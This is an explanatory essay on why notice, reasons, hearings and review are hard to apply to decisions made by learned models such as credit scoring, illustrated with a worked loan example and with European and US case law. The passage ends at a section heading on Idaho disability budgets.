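# Explanation and review of machine-learning decisions: why procedural safeguards are hard to apply

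## How decisions made by rules are explained and reviewed, and what learned models change

Procedural safeguards protect people when an organisation makes or checks a decision about them. They include telling the person about the decision, giving reasons, listening to objections and reviewing the case. Public agencies often have to provide them when they stop a benefit, and lenders and employers have to provide some of them when they turn down an application. Most of these safeguards developed for rule-based decisions, in which an official, or later a computer, applied conditions that people had written in advance. Many organisations now also use learned models, which are programs that make predictions about a person using a method derived from past data rather than written by people. How well each older safeguard works on such decisions depends on its underlying assumptions.

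### What the safeguards assume

Notice means telling the decision subject, the person the decision is about, what the organisation has decided or is about to decide. A bare announcement does little good. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), an article on automated decisions in American public agencies, Citron writes that a notice's adequacy depends on whether it informs people of the issues, the evidence against them and how the agency decides.

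People who give a reason for a decision typically invoke a rule, standard or norm that applies beyond that case, as the legal scholar Frederick Schauer observed in a passage that appears in *The Case Against Explainability* (2023). For example, a lender that refuses an applicant because of unpaid debts commits itself, at least loosely, to treating unpaid debts the same way next time.

A hearing lets the person affected by a decision present evidence and arguments to someone who might still change it. In human review, a second person re-examines the case and has the power to change the result. An appeal takes the dispute to a separate body, which usually works from the first decision maker's record.

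All five safeguards assume that a reason existed before the decision, that somebody can state it, and that other people can check it against the facts and the norm that should govern the case. American courts judge an agency's action on the grounds in its record and reject rationales that the agency constructs afterwards. According to Citron, this makes agencies weigh a policy before they impose it. Human officials often fall short of this standard. A caseworker may refuse an application on a hunch and look up the rule later, but the applicant can still read and dispute the rule that the caseworker cites.

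### A refusal under a written rule

Suppose a lender's only rule is to refuse anyone who has had arrears on a credit account in the last 24 months. It refuses an applicant, citing arrears on a store card eleven months ago. She has never held that card, so she asks to see the entry. The date of birth is not hers, and she works out that the debt belongs to another woman with the same name. She sends proof of identity, a member of staff deletes the entry and applies the rule again, and she gets the loan.

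Every step was easy because the decision depended on one fact and one condition. The letter identified the fact, and her document was direct evidence about it. The reviewer needed no special skill, and an appeal body could have repeated the process in a few minutes. She could also have challenged the rule by arguing that 24 months is too long or that arrears during a hospital stay should not count. The lender might have disagreed, but both sides would have understood what the dispute was about.

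The mix-up is realistic. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) lists public records of another person with the same name among the errors that get into lending data.

### Hand-written software had already strained the safeguards

Even before machine learning, many people did not get a review as clear as that. Citron examined software that American agencies used for welfare benefits, child support and airport screening, much of which ran on rules written by programmers. The programmers changed policy as they translated it into code. In Colorado they put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast and cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised.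 The state did not publish the code, so neither the patients nor other outsiders could read the rule.

Such a program both decides individual cases and makes general policy, which American law treats separately. People have a right to be heard in their own cases, and the public has a right to comment on policy. Citron gives the example of a sixty-year-old woman who loses her apartment, spends two weeks at her sister's and then lives on the street. The benefits system classes her as not homeless. A caseworker may have misinterpreted her stay with her sister, or a programmer may have excluded everyone who stays with relatives, contrary to federal law. The woman cannot find out which error occurred, and the two call for different remedies.

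The individual safeguards worked poorly too. Some notices from the Colorado system gave no reason for stopping a benefit. The system kept no audit trail (a record of the facts and rules behind each step), so staff could not reconstruct a case. Officials who checked a computer's output tended to trust it, which is known as automation bias. Even confusion between people with the same name was hard to correct. When a federal matching program attached a $206,000 child-support debt to the wrong man, he and his lawyer needed over two months to convince the district attorney's office of the mistake.

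Citron also found a flaw in how American courts decide what procedure a person is owed. Courts weigh the cost of an extra step against its likely benefit. Having an expert decipher a program for one claimant seems too expensive because the calculation includes the full cost but only the benefit in that case. Once the expert has found a bad rule and a programmer has corrected it, every later claimant benefits at almost no further cost.

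Citron acknowledges that Colorado was a worst case, and the worry that hearing officers will defer to computers draws on research into operators of other automated systems. Still, the record is enough to show that written rules do not guarantee usable reasons once they are coded into software. Somebody could, in principle, trace all of these failures. An auditor could find the coded rule behind the Medicaid refusals, compare it with the statute and correct it, even if Colorado took two years to do so. The article's main remedy, compulsory audit trails, depends on there being a rule to record.

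### How a learned model arrives at its answer

Suppose the lender replaces its one-line rule with a learned model made of 400 decision trees, which together use 80 inputs about each applicant. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. To grow one, a training program takes a random sample of the lender's past loans, including the inputs for each loan and whether it was repaid. The program tries many questions, such as "Is monthly income above 2,100?" or "Is the newest account under 14 months old?", and keeps the one that best separates the repaid loans from the rest. It then repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups, and continues splitting until the groups are small. For each final group, it stores the share of past borrowers who repaid. The program grows the next tree from a different sample.

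A new applicant lands in one final group in each tree, and the model averages the 400 shares:

p̂(x) = (p₁(x) + p₂(x) + … + p₄₀₀(x)) / 400

For the applicant with the namesake, the shares add up to 184, which gives a predicted chance of repayment of 0.46. The lender refuses her because it approves only applicants with a predicted chance above 0.50, which requires a total above 200.

The training program includes a question in a decision tree only because it sorted past loans well. New accounts may be correlated with default because people in difficulty open them, because young people do, or because of how the lender chose its customers in some earlier year. The program does not distinguish between these explanations. In that sense the model contains correlations but no reasons, since nobody decided that a recent account should count against an applicant, or why.

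The data also limit what the model can predict. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, points out that developers often rely on records collected for another purpose, and so predict a proxy for what they care about. A judge may want to know whether a defendant would commit a serious crime if released, but the available data show arrests for any crime.

People do make one openly normative choice here, the threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues specify its role by distinguishing three versions of the decision. If the lender could see the future, it would approve exactly those who will repay. Since it cannot, it sets a threshold, τ, based on the risk it will tolerate, and would like to approve everyone whose true probability of repayment, p(x), exceeds τ. In practice it has only an estimate, p̂, and recorded inputs, x̃, which may be wrong, so it approves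 when p̂(x̃) > τ.

A refusal can therefore follow the lender's policy correctly and still turn away someone who would have repaid. Even if 0.46 were the exact true probability of repayment, 46 of every 100 applicants like her would have repaid, and the lender would be following its policy in refusing them all.

### Three sources of opacity

An applicant cannot always find out how a model reached its decision just by asking. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity that call for different responses. The first is secrecy, where the lender or its supplier keeps the model confidential. A disclosure order would solve this. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code or statistics, and an adviser can help with that. The third is complexity that remains even after full disclosure to experts.

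The example illustrates this last kind. If there are six questions to answer about the applicant in each tree, her refusal consists of 2,400 answers and 400 shares. The lender could print them all, and a specialist could check the arithmetic, but no one reading the accurate printout could say in a sentence why the result was 0.46. The same input may appear hundreds of times, raising the share in some trees and lowering it in others, depending on the questions before it. An audit trail would provide this same printout, which would solve the Colorado problem of lost records but help the applicant understand her refusal little better than before.

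Strandburg adds that people can read a written rule before issuing it and try to imagine whom it will treat badly. With an opaque model, one whose path from inputs to output people cannot follow even with full access, they can inspect the training data, the inputs, the chosen outcome and the test results, but not the logic. Some learned models are not opaque, such as a short points table fitted to data, which anyone can add up. An organisation that says its model is too complex to explain may instead be keeping it secret, so it is worth asking whether the obstacle is complexity or secrecy before accepting that nothing can be done.

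### The same refusal under a learned model

Notice is still quite useful if it includes the data. An applicant could spot the store card in a letter that lists all 80 inputs as the lender recorded them, but not in one that gives only the score and the threshold.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reach the same view using the example of a mortgage applicant whose bank has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. The bank might tell her which changed input would have led to approval (a counterfactual explanation), but that exposes the error only if the explanation concerns the ratio. Asking her to confirm her file takes less effort and catches the error directly. They say this guarantees that any input error will come to light. That seems too strong for a model with 80 inputs, because some will be computed quantities, such as the six-month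 trend in a balance, that few people could verify from memory.

Of the procedural safeguards, giving reasons is the one that learned models weaken most. The lender can truthfully tell the applicant that her score fell short. It can also use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output made afterwards, such as a list of the inputs that mattered most. But the threshold is the only rule that the lender adopted beforehand and then applied to her, so it cannot cite any other as its reason.

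At a hearing, the applicant can still prove that the arrears are not hers, but this may not reverse the refusal. Suppose the arrears affect her path in 90 of the 400 trees, and deleting them raises her share in those trees by 0.20 on average. Her total rises by 18 to 202, her score becomes 0.505, and she gets the loan. If the arrears affect only 60 trees, her total rises to 196, her score is 0.49, and the refusal stands. The same proof settled the case under the written rule, but here nobody can tell whether it will change the decision without running the model again.

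Freiesleben and colleagues want decision subjects to have what-if access, meaning permission to run the model on altered inputs and see the result. If a rejected loan applicant corrects an input and the new score clears the threshold, the lender can hardly uphold the rejection without casting doubt on its own model.

Evidence outside the 80 inputs is harder to use. She may have signed a contract for a better-paid job that starts next month, for example. The model has no input for this, so she must persuade somebody that it would shift her chances far enough. Huang and Grote describe a similar difficulty with a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan patient, plausibly because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. The patient has thalassemia, a blood condition that in their example leaves him with too much iron, so the pattern does not apply to him. He can win that argument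 only if he knows some medicine. Joshi (2020), in *Machine Learning and the Imperative for Reinvigorating Procedural Justice*, sees a more general tension between fair hearings and decisions that rest on historical data and preset parameters.

A human reviewer who wants to take the job contract into account needs to know what the score already reflects. Strandburg illustrates this kind of problem with two American examples. An official can apply a fixed blood-alcohol limit for drivers without knowing the basis for it, but a judge cannot sensibly decide whether to depart from a recommended sentence without knowing which factors it already includes. The lender's reviewer is in the judge's position. The score may already reflect the applicant's career prospects through some combination of inputs, in which case extra credit for the contract would count them twice, or it may not reflect them at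 all. The reviewer can check the inputs, rerun the model, or put the score aside and decide afresh from the file. Only a fresh decision deals with the contract properly, but it gives up much of the saving that led the lender to buy a model.

An appeal body can ask whether the lender used the right data and the right version of the model, whether the law allows the inputs, and whether anyone tested the model's accuracy. These are substantial questions, but the body can answer them only if the lender kept the inputs and the model as they were on the day of the decision. They also mostly concern the system. To judge whether this applicant deserved the loan, the body has only the model's score. It may also learn that another model, equally accurate and built from the same data, would have scored her at 0.52. Freiesleben and colleagues regard such disagreement, known as predictive multiplicity,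 as a ground for challenging the decision.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Debates about these systems are difficult partly because "explanation" covers several tasks. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) distinguishes global explanation, which describes how the whole model works, from local explanation, which accounts for one decision. The lender might truthfully report that income matters most across all its applicants, even if income had little to do with this applicant's refusal.

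*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) distinguishes justification from explanation. A justification shows why a decision is good, but does not necessarily describe how anyone reached it. *The Case Against Explainability* instead treats explanation as a part of justification. This second usage fits court judgments well, because a judge's reasoning is supposed to both explain the decision and justify it.

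The looser definition is more useful for learned models because either a faithful explanation or a justification can be given without the other. All 2,400 answered questions together form a faithful explanation, one that correctly reports what the model did, but they don't establish whether the lender should have refused. A loan officer could also defend the refusal by citing the applicant's heavy debts when something else contributed more to the score.

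*Mathematical decisions and non-causal elements of explainable AI* (2019) describes an algorithm that takes five measurable features of a job applicant, Nora, and rejects her based on correlations between such features and the outcome. Those correlations are the entire explanation. If one of them links her ethnicity to the rejection, someone still has to ask why the link exists and whether any acceptable norm permits its use. A more detailed description of the algorithm will not answer those questions.

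Huang and Grote draw the distinction differently and reserve "justification" for defending the use of a model on a whole population. They distinguish it from contestation, in which one person shows that a decision already made was wrong, and from recourse, in which the person changes their circumstances to get a better decision next time. Under this division, developers and decision makers must show that a model is reliable overall, while the decision subject must find the error in her own case. A lending model that is right 95 times in 100 may well pass the developers' test, but an applicant contesting a decision must then show that hers is one of the five errors, usually with far less information than the lender has.

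The weight of that burden depends on whether the evidence has to trigger a review or overturn the decision. Huang and Grote set a separate standard for each. Triggering a review requires a serious possibility of error, and they build their account of contestation on this lower standard. The applicant's proof of identity met both standards under the written rule. With the learned model, it should still be enough to get her a review, but the lender has to rerun the model or decide the case afresh to determine whether she gets the loan.

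## What European statutes and judgments require

Two European courts have ruled that software that can learn creates problems for review that fixed rules do not. Both were deciding whether laws on the powers of public authorities were valid. The rules that bind lenders and employers as well as public authorities come mainly from data protection law, and the EU's highest court confirmed only in 2025 that those rules include a right to an explanation.

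### Two rulings on systems that learn

In 2018 the French Parliament gave public authorities wider power to decide individual cases by algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged the law before the Conseil constitutionnel, which can review French statutes before they take effect. They objected that a self-learning algorithm might revise its own rules, so an authority would no longer know which rules it had applied.

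The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018) upheld the law but interpreted it strictly. An authority may assess someone by algorithm alone only under rules and criteria that it defined in advance. It must control the processing, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. The judges therefore held that an authority cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

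The ruling also requires the authority to tell the person that it used an algorithm and to describe the algorithm's main features on request. If the authority cannot disclose how the algorithm works because of a legally protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. Officials who hear an administrative appeal may not rely on it alone either, so someone who objects should get at least some human judgment. If the case goes to court, the judge can require the authority to disclose the algorithm's characteristics.

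Under the Passenger Name Record Directive, national units compare airline booking records with databases of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to identify unknown suspects. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the word "pre-determined" excludes machine-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review.

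The judges also gave a reason that does not depend on that word. Because such technology is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged a passenger. In that case, staff could not properly check the result, and the passenger might lose the right to an effective judicial remedy under Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, especially when trying to show discrimination.

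For the systems that remain lawful, the CJEU requires staff to check every match individually against clear and objective criteria, keep records, and look for discriminatory results. If their conclusion differs from the computer's, theirs takes priority. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work so that they can decide whether to sue, although the authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. In court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs work, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake.

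How staff should carry out these checks is much less clear. In *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula note that the judges left the review rules to national governments with little guidance. They also doubt that officials can engage seriously with thousands of false matches. Even accurate criteria could produce that many. Suppose that 10 million people fly, that 100 of them are genuine suspects, and that the criteria flag 99 of those suspects and one in every thousand other passengers. Staff then have to review about 10,100 people, of whom about 10,000 are innocent.

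### Whether the rulings reach a frozen model

The lender's model of 400 decision trees does not change after training, so the same inputs will produce the same score next month. Neither court discussed a model that stays fixed after training, so it is unclear whether an authority could use one.

Thönnes (2022) argues in *A Directive altered beyond recognition* that the CJEU banned only those self-learning algorithms that can change their criteria without human involvement, those too opaque to allow an effective remedy, or both. This contradicts the popular reading that the court banned all self-learning algorithms. Thönnes thinks the narrower ban may still cover most of the software available in 2022, but warns that security agencies could avoid it by choosing the right system.

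Janneke Gerards, in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), also finds the passage ambiguous. Gerards compares training to taking a snapshot, because developers validate an algorithm at one moment but the data keep changing. Letting the algorithm update itself keeps it current but makes it easy to lose track of how it works. Freezing it avoids that loss of control, but the model gradually goes out of date.

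Freezing a model does not make it less opaque, however. The 2,400 answers behind the loan refusal are as hard to summarise in a model that never changes as in one that changes every night. The CJEU judges worried that nobody might be able to tell why the program flagged someone. That worry applies equally to a frozen model, although a government could point out that the court made its remark about opacity while discussing self-learning systems.

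The French ruling probably reaches further. Its ban on self-revising algorithms does not apply to a frozen model, but the duty to explain "in detail" and intelligibly covers any algorithm that an authority uses as the sole basis for a decision. A full printout of the 400 trees would be detailed but unintelligible, while a list of the five most important inputs would be intelligible but not very detailed. An authority could meet both requirements far more easily with a readable model, such as a short points table.

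It is harder to say whether a frozen model applies rules that the authority "defined in advance". The trees exist in advance, but a training program chose the questions in them. The authority might reply that it adopted those questions when it approved the model. It could say the same of a model that it retrains every quarter, provided that someone approves each new version. But approval would usually rest on test results, since the staff could not follow the logic of the trees. Good test results are not enough if validation means knowing which rules the authority will apply to people, which was the senators' concern.

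### The GDPR and the dispute over a right to explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds companies as well as public bodies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least allow the person to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards.

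Under Article 15(1)(h), people can ask the controller, the organisation responsible for the processing, for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions and about their significance and expected consequences.

Neither article mentions an explanation of the decision. Recital 71 does, but it is part of the introductory text, which guides interpretation and does not create rights by itself. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi therefore concluded that the GDPR contained no right to have a particular decision explained, and that people could expect only a general account of how a system works. Selbst and Powles replied that year that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision.

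On the narrow reading, the lender in the loan example could tell every applicant that it uses 80 inputs, that income usually matters most, and that it refuses anyone with a score of 0.50 or less. All of this would be true, but it would not explain why the applicant with the namesake got 0.46.

Companies could also avoid explaining a decision because the organisation that calculates a score is often not the one that makes the decision. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a bank refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant her score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. The bank could not explain the score because it had not calculated it, and SCHUFA could answer that the bank had made the decision.

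In December 2023, the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter, carry out or end a contract, according to the law firm Arthur Cox in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The agency that holds the model therefore has to justify its use of automation and answer requests for information.

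The phrase "draws strongly" is open to dispute. A bank that refuses everyone below a fixed score clearly meets the test, but one whose loan officers read each file and approve a third of the low scorers may not. In that case, the applicant might have no rights under Article 22 against either the bank or the company that produced the score.

### What counts as meaningful information

The leading case on what an explanation must contain arose when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of that assessment. The agency replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed trade-secret protection for the rest.

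In October 2019 a federal court held that this was not enough. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment, but the city refused, even though the agency had told her nothing more. She then went to the Vienna administrative court, which referred questions to the CJEU. The CJEU answered in February 2025, more than five years after she had obtained a final judgment in her favour.

There was also reason to doubt the information the agency had sent CK. According to the Vienna court, it showed that her credit standing was very good, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

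An expert whom the Vienna court appointed listed the minimum that CK needed:

- the personal data that the agency had processed, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the agency gave her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

To let her check the answers, the expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had produced under the same calculation rule in the six months before and after hers.

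In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR provides "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both the decision-making mechanism and its result. The court relied largely on the provision's purpose, since people need to understand the reasons for an automated decision before they can use their Article 22 rights to comment on it or contest it. The judgment supports Selbst and Powles's side of the dispute over whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation.

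The controller must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not satisfy this duty, because most people could not use either. The controller must explain the calculation even if it is complex. According to the CJEU's press notice, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which data the controller used and how, so a list of inputs alone would not be enough.

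The judgment does not prevent a national court from ordering disclosure of a formula along with a plain explanation of it. This may matter in cases like CK's, where the factors, values and intervals sound like parts of a points table that a person could add up with a little help. If the agency used such a table, the obstacle was secrecy, and disclosing what was on the expert's list would have removed it. With the 400 trees, the same list would produce a printout that helps nobody, so the judges' objection to raw disclosure is much more convincing.

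### The Court's counterfactual suggestion

The judges said, as an example, that for profiling like that in CK's case, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and a lender can produce one without describing any trees. If the arrears affected 90 trees in the loan example, the lender could write that without the arrears the score would have been 0.505 instead of 0.46, enough for approval. An applicant who has never had arrears would then know what to dispute.

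The suggestion is optional and doesn't specify which changes the lender should report. A lender with 80 inputs could vary any one of them or any of 3,160 pairs, and each input can take many values. It could truthfully report that an extra 300 euros of monthly income would have led to approval, without mentioning the arrears. The applicant would learn how to improve her chances next time (recourse), but not that her file contained another woman's debt.

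The opening words of Article 15(1) of the GDPR partly make up for this by giving people access to their data. The CJEU pointed out that the right to check one's data comes from these words. An applicant should therefore ask for the recorded inputs as well as an explanation. In the loan example, the applicant could find the error in the inputs and use the counterfactual to see that it affected the decision.

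It is harder to check whether the explanation itself is true. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be detailed enough for the person to verify it. The CJEU's ruling requires an account of what the controller "actually applied", so a false account breaches the GDPR, but the ruling does not give the person the comparison scores that the expert wanted. CK had grounds for suspicion only because a good score did not match a refusal, a discrepancy that the judges said the agency must explain. If the agency had sent her a false but plausible explanation, she would probably have had no reason to question it.

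### Trade secrets

A controller can still argue that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a general exclusion, because EU law requires competing interests to be balanced in each case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

The controller must instead give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides whether the person may see all of it or only part. The authority or court should look for a way to communicate the information that respects other people's rights, and the balancing should not leave the person with nothing.

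This procedure works better for CK's problem than for an opaque model. An official who receives a secret points table can confirm within an hour that the agency applied it as described, but checking a model made of 400 decision trees requires the person's inputs, the exact version of the model and someone able to run it. The judgment requires the authority or court to balance the interests but addresses none of these practical needs.

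French administrative law is stricter about secrecy. The Conseil constitutionnel requires an authority that cannot disclose how its algorithm works to stop relying on the algorithm alone, without any weighing of interests. The difference is understandable, since a company may have a legitimate commercial interest in keeping its scoring method secret, while a public authority has a weaker claim to decide people's cases by secret rules.

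### The AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive

The GDPR rights described so far apply only when a decision is solely automated or when the person making it closely follows an automated score. Two newer laws also cover decisions in which a person plays a larger part.

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. High-risk systems include most of those that assess creditworthiness, eligibility for public benefits or job applicants. Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation from the deployer, the organisation using the system.

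Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. It applies whenever the creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer made the final decision. It provides for both an explanation and a review, which makes it the most complete of these provisions for someone refused a loan.

| Provision | Trigger | Duty | Gap |
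|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22(3) | A significant decision that is solely automated, including a score on which others draw strongly | Explain the procedure and principles applied; allow human intervention, comment and contestation | Real human involvement can take a decision outside these rights |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk AI system | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Gives the decision subject no right to a review |
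| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on the output of most kinds of listed high-risk system, which the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | No right to a new decision; applies only where other EU law does not already give the right |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | Explain the assessment, hear the consumer, and review both the assessment and the decision on request | Covers consumer credit only; the lender reviews its own decision |

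Article 86 suits learned models in one respect, because it requires an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, and an organisation can describe both without examining the model's internal workings. A housing office could explain that the score placed an applicant in a low-priority group and that an official then confirmed the ranking after reading a medical letter. This would help the applicant see where a person could have intervened, but it might not explain the score itself.

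None of these provisions specifies in detail what a reviewer must do. The Consumer Credit Directive requires the lender to review the assessment on request, but a member of staff might simply confirm that the score was 0.46 and the threshold was 0.50. The AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This comes closer to meaningful human review, although it omits the time and information a reviewer needs.

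### Dates and pending changes

Member states have had to apply the Consumer Credit Directive's rules since 20 November 2026. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in areas such as credit, benefits and recruitment were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave final approval to amendments to the Act in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

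The Commission's draft delayed the part of the Act that contains Article 14 and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, but left Article 86, which is in a different part, on the original timetable. Article 86 would therefore have given people a right to an explanation of high-risk systems more than a year before the rules defining those systems took effect. An organisation that received a request in the meantime could have argued that it had no such system yet.

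The Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the proposal for turning a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also allow an organisation to treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a human could take the same decision.

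This change would matter to a lender that has loan officers but prefers to automate every refusal. At present, an applicant can argue that the automation is unnecessary because the officers could decide her case. She would lose that argument under the Commission's wording. She would keep her rights to human intervention and to contest the refusal, so the change mostly affects whether the lender may automate the decision.

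The member states seem unwilling to accept it. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early Council compromise text appeared to have removed the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) then announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes how that position would affect AI training, sensitive data and the definition of personal data, but mentions no change to Article 22. This suggests that the Council would leave the article much as it is, though the evidence is weak because a news report may omit details of a long legal text. Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, so the existing Article 22 remains in force for now.

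### Whether technical explanations can satisfy these duties

Some researchers doubt that any explanation of an opaque model could meet these legal standards. Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that post-hoc explanations fail when the people giving and receiving them have opposing interests. Different methods give different explanations of the same decision, and each requires choices about its settings. A lender that refuses a loan usually wants the refusal to stand, and because it chooses the method and settings, it can pick the explanation that suits it best. The applicant cannot tell that the lender had other explanations to choose from.

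A more basic problem is that the CJEU asks for the "principles actually applied", but the lender adopted only one, its threshold. A feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the score, may look like a set of principles without being one. If it attributes 30% of the refusal to a recently opened account, that doesn't mean the lender has adopted a view about recent accounts that it could defend or the applicant could dispute.

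The best reply is that the CJEU reads the law as requiring less than this. The judges required a controller to give the person enough information to express a view and contest the decision, not to show that each correlation is reasonable. They suggested that a statement of how changed inputs would affect the result might be sufficient. Such a statement can be exact. If the lender deletes the arrears, runs the same version of the model and reports the result, 0.505, it is reporting a fact about the model. An authority with access to that version can repeat the test, which also limits the lender's freedom to choose a convenient explanation.

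This reply works for errors in the data and for the effect of particular inputs. It works less well when an applicant's data are correct but she thinks the model has misjudged her. She may learn that a higher income would have changed the result, but that alone gives her no grounds to say the refusal was wrong. Her right to contest the decision then depends on a human reviewer willing to look beyond the score.

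An organisation may also be unable to give an adequate explanation by any method. European judges have so far put the burden of this on the organisation, although critics see it as a reason to think the duty to explain is unrealistic. The French ruling forbids an authority to decide by an algorithm alone if it cannot explain the result in detail, and the CJEU will not accept complexity as an excuse from a credit agency. A lender that cannot explain its model's results could use a readable model, or have its staff decide the application from the file.

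## What courts and statutes in the United States and Britain require

The United States has no general law like the GDPR. Its Constitution forbids public bodies to deprive a person of life, liberty or property without due process of law. This requirement can protect someone who loses a benefit or a secure job, or who faces prison, but it doesn't bind private lenders. Separate statutes set out lenders' duties to applicants they reject. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament rewrote its rules on automated decisions in 2025.

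### The three factors of Mathews v. Eldridge

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that the government could stop a man's disability benefits without first giving him an oral hearing. To decide how much process a person is due, American courts still weigh the three factors from that case:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and the probable value of any further safeguard;
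- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguard would require.

Suppose a benefits agency uses a learned model for 10,000 decisions a year and finds in testing that 5% are wrong. It can expect about 500 mistakes a year. Most offices know less than this about their caseworkers' errors. The agency can also measure the error rate among people with similar scores, but it cannot tell which decisions are wrong. A claimant may be sure hers is wrong, because she knows her own circumstances, but she cannot estimate how often the model fails for people like her. If the agency has never tested the model, nobody can estimate the risk.

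The cost of a further safeguard varies widely. Showing people their recorded inputs and rerunning the model after a correction cost very little. If a caseworker's review costs $50, reviewing all 10,000 decisions costs $500,000, or $1,000 for each of the 500 mistakes even if the caseworkers catch every one. Reviewing only the 1,000 people who ask would cost $50,000, but that works only if people with wrong decisions have enough information to know they should ask. Independent testing is a single expense that can prevent errors for everyone. Citron thought courts miss this benefit when they consider one claimant at a time.

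### Teacher scores that nobody could recompute

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly on how much their students' test results improved compared with the state average. A software company, SAS, calculated each teacher's score by dividing the teacher's estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A score below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

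SAS treated its method as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district, which did not check the scores. Teachers could not recompute their own scores, and neither could an expert for their union, who had far more access to the code than any teacher would get. The district also would not promptly correct an individual teacher's score. It told teachers that changing one person's data meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's results.

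The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), allowed the teachers' procedural due process claim to go forward. The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers knew the laboratory's general methods and had questioned its director, but they could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court had held that this denied them due process. The Houston judge thought the teachers were in much the same position. SAS could keep its methods secret, but a public employer that could not offer due process while relying on those methods would have to give up the policy.

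The judge defined accuracy narrowly for this purpose, so the teachers needed a way to check only that SAS had applied its own formula correctly to the right data. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the scores measured good teaching. The Constitution requires only a rational link between such a policy and its aim, and one of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results.

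The parties settled in October 2017 (Education Week, 2017), so the court never gave a final judgment and other courts need not follow its reasoning. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement ended dismissals based on these scores because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

The main obstacle in Houston was secrecy. To check her own score, a teacher would have needed both the formula and the test data of other teachers' students, because each score depended on comparisons with those students.

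### Disability budgets in Idaho

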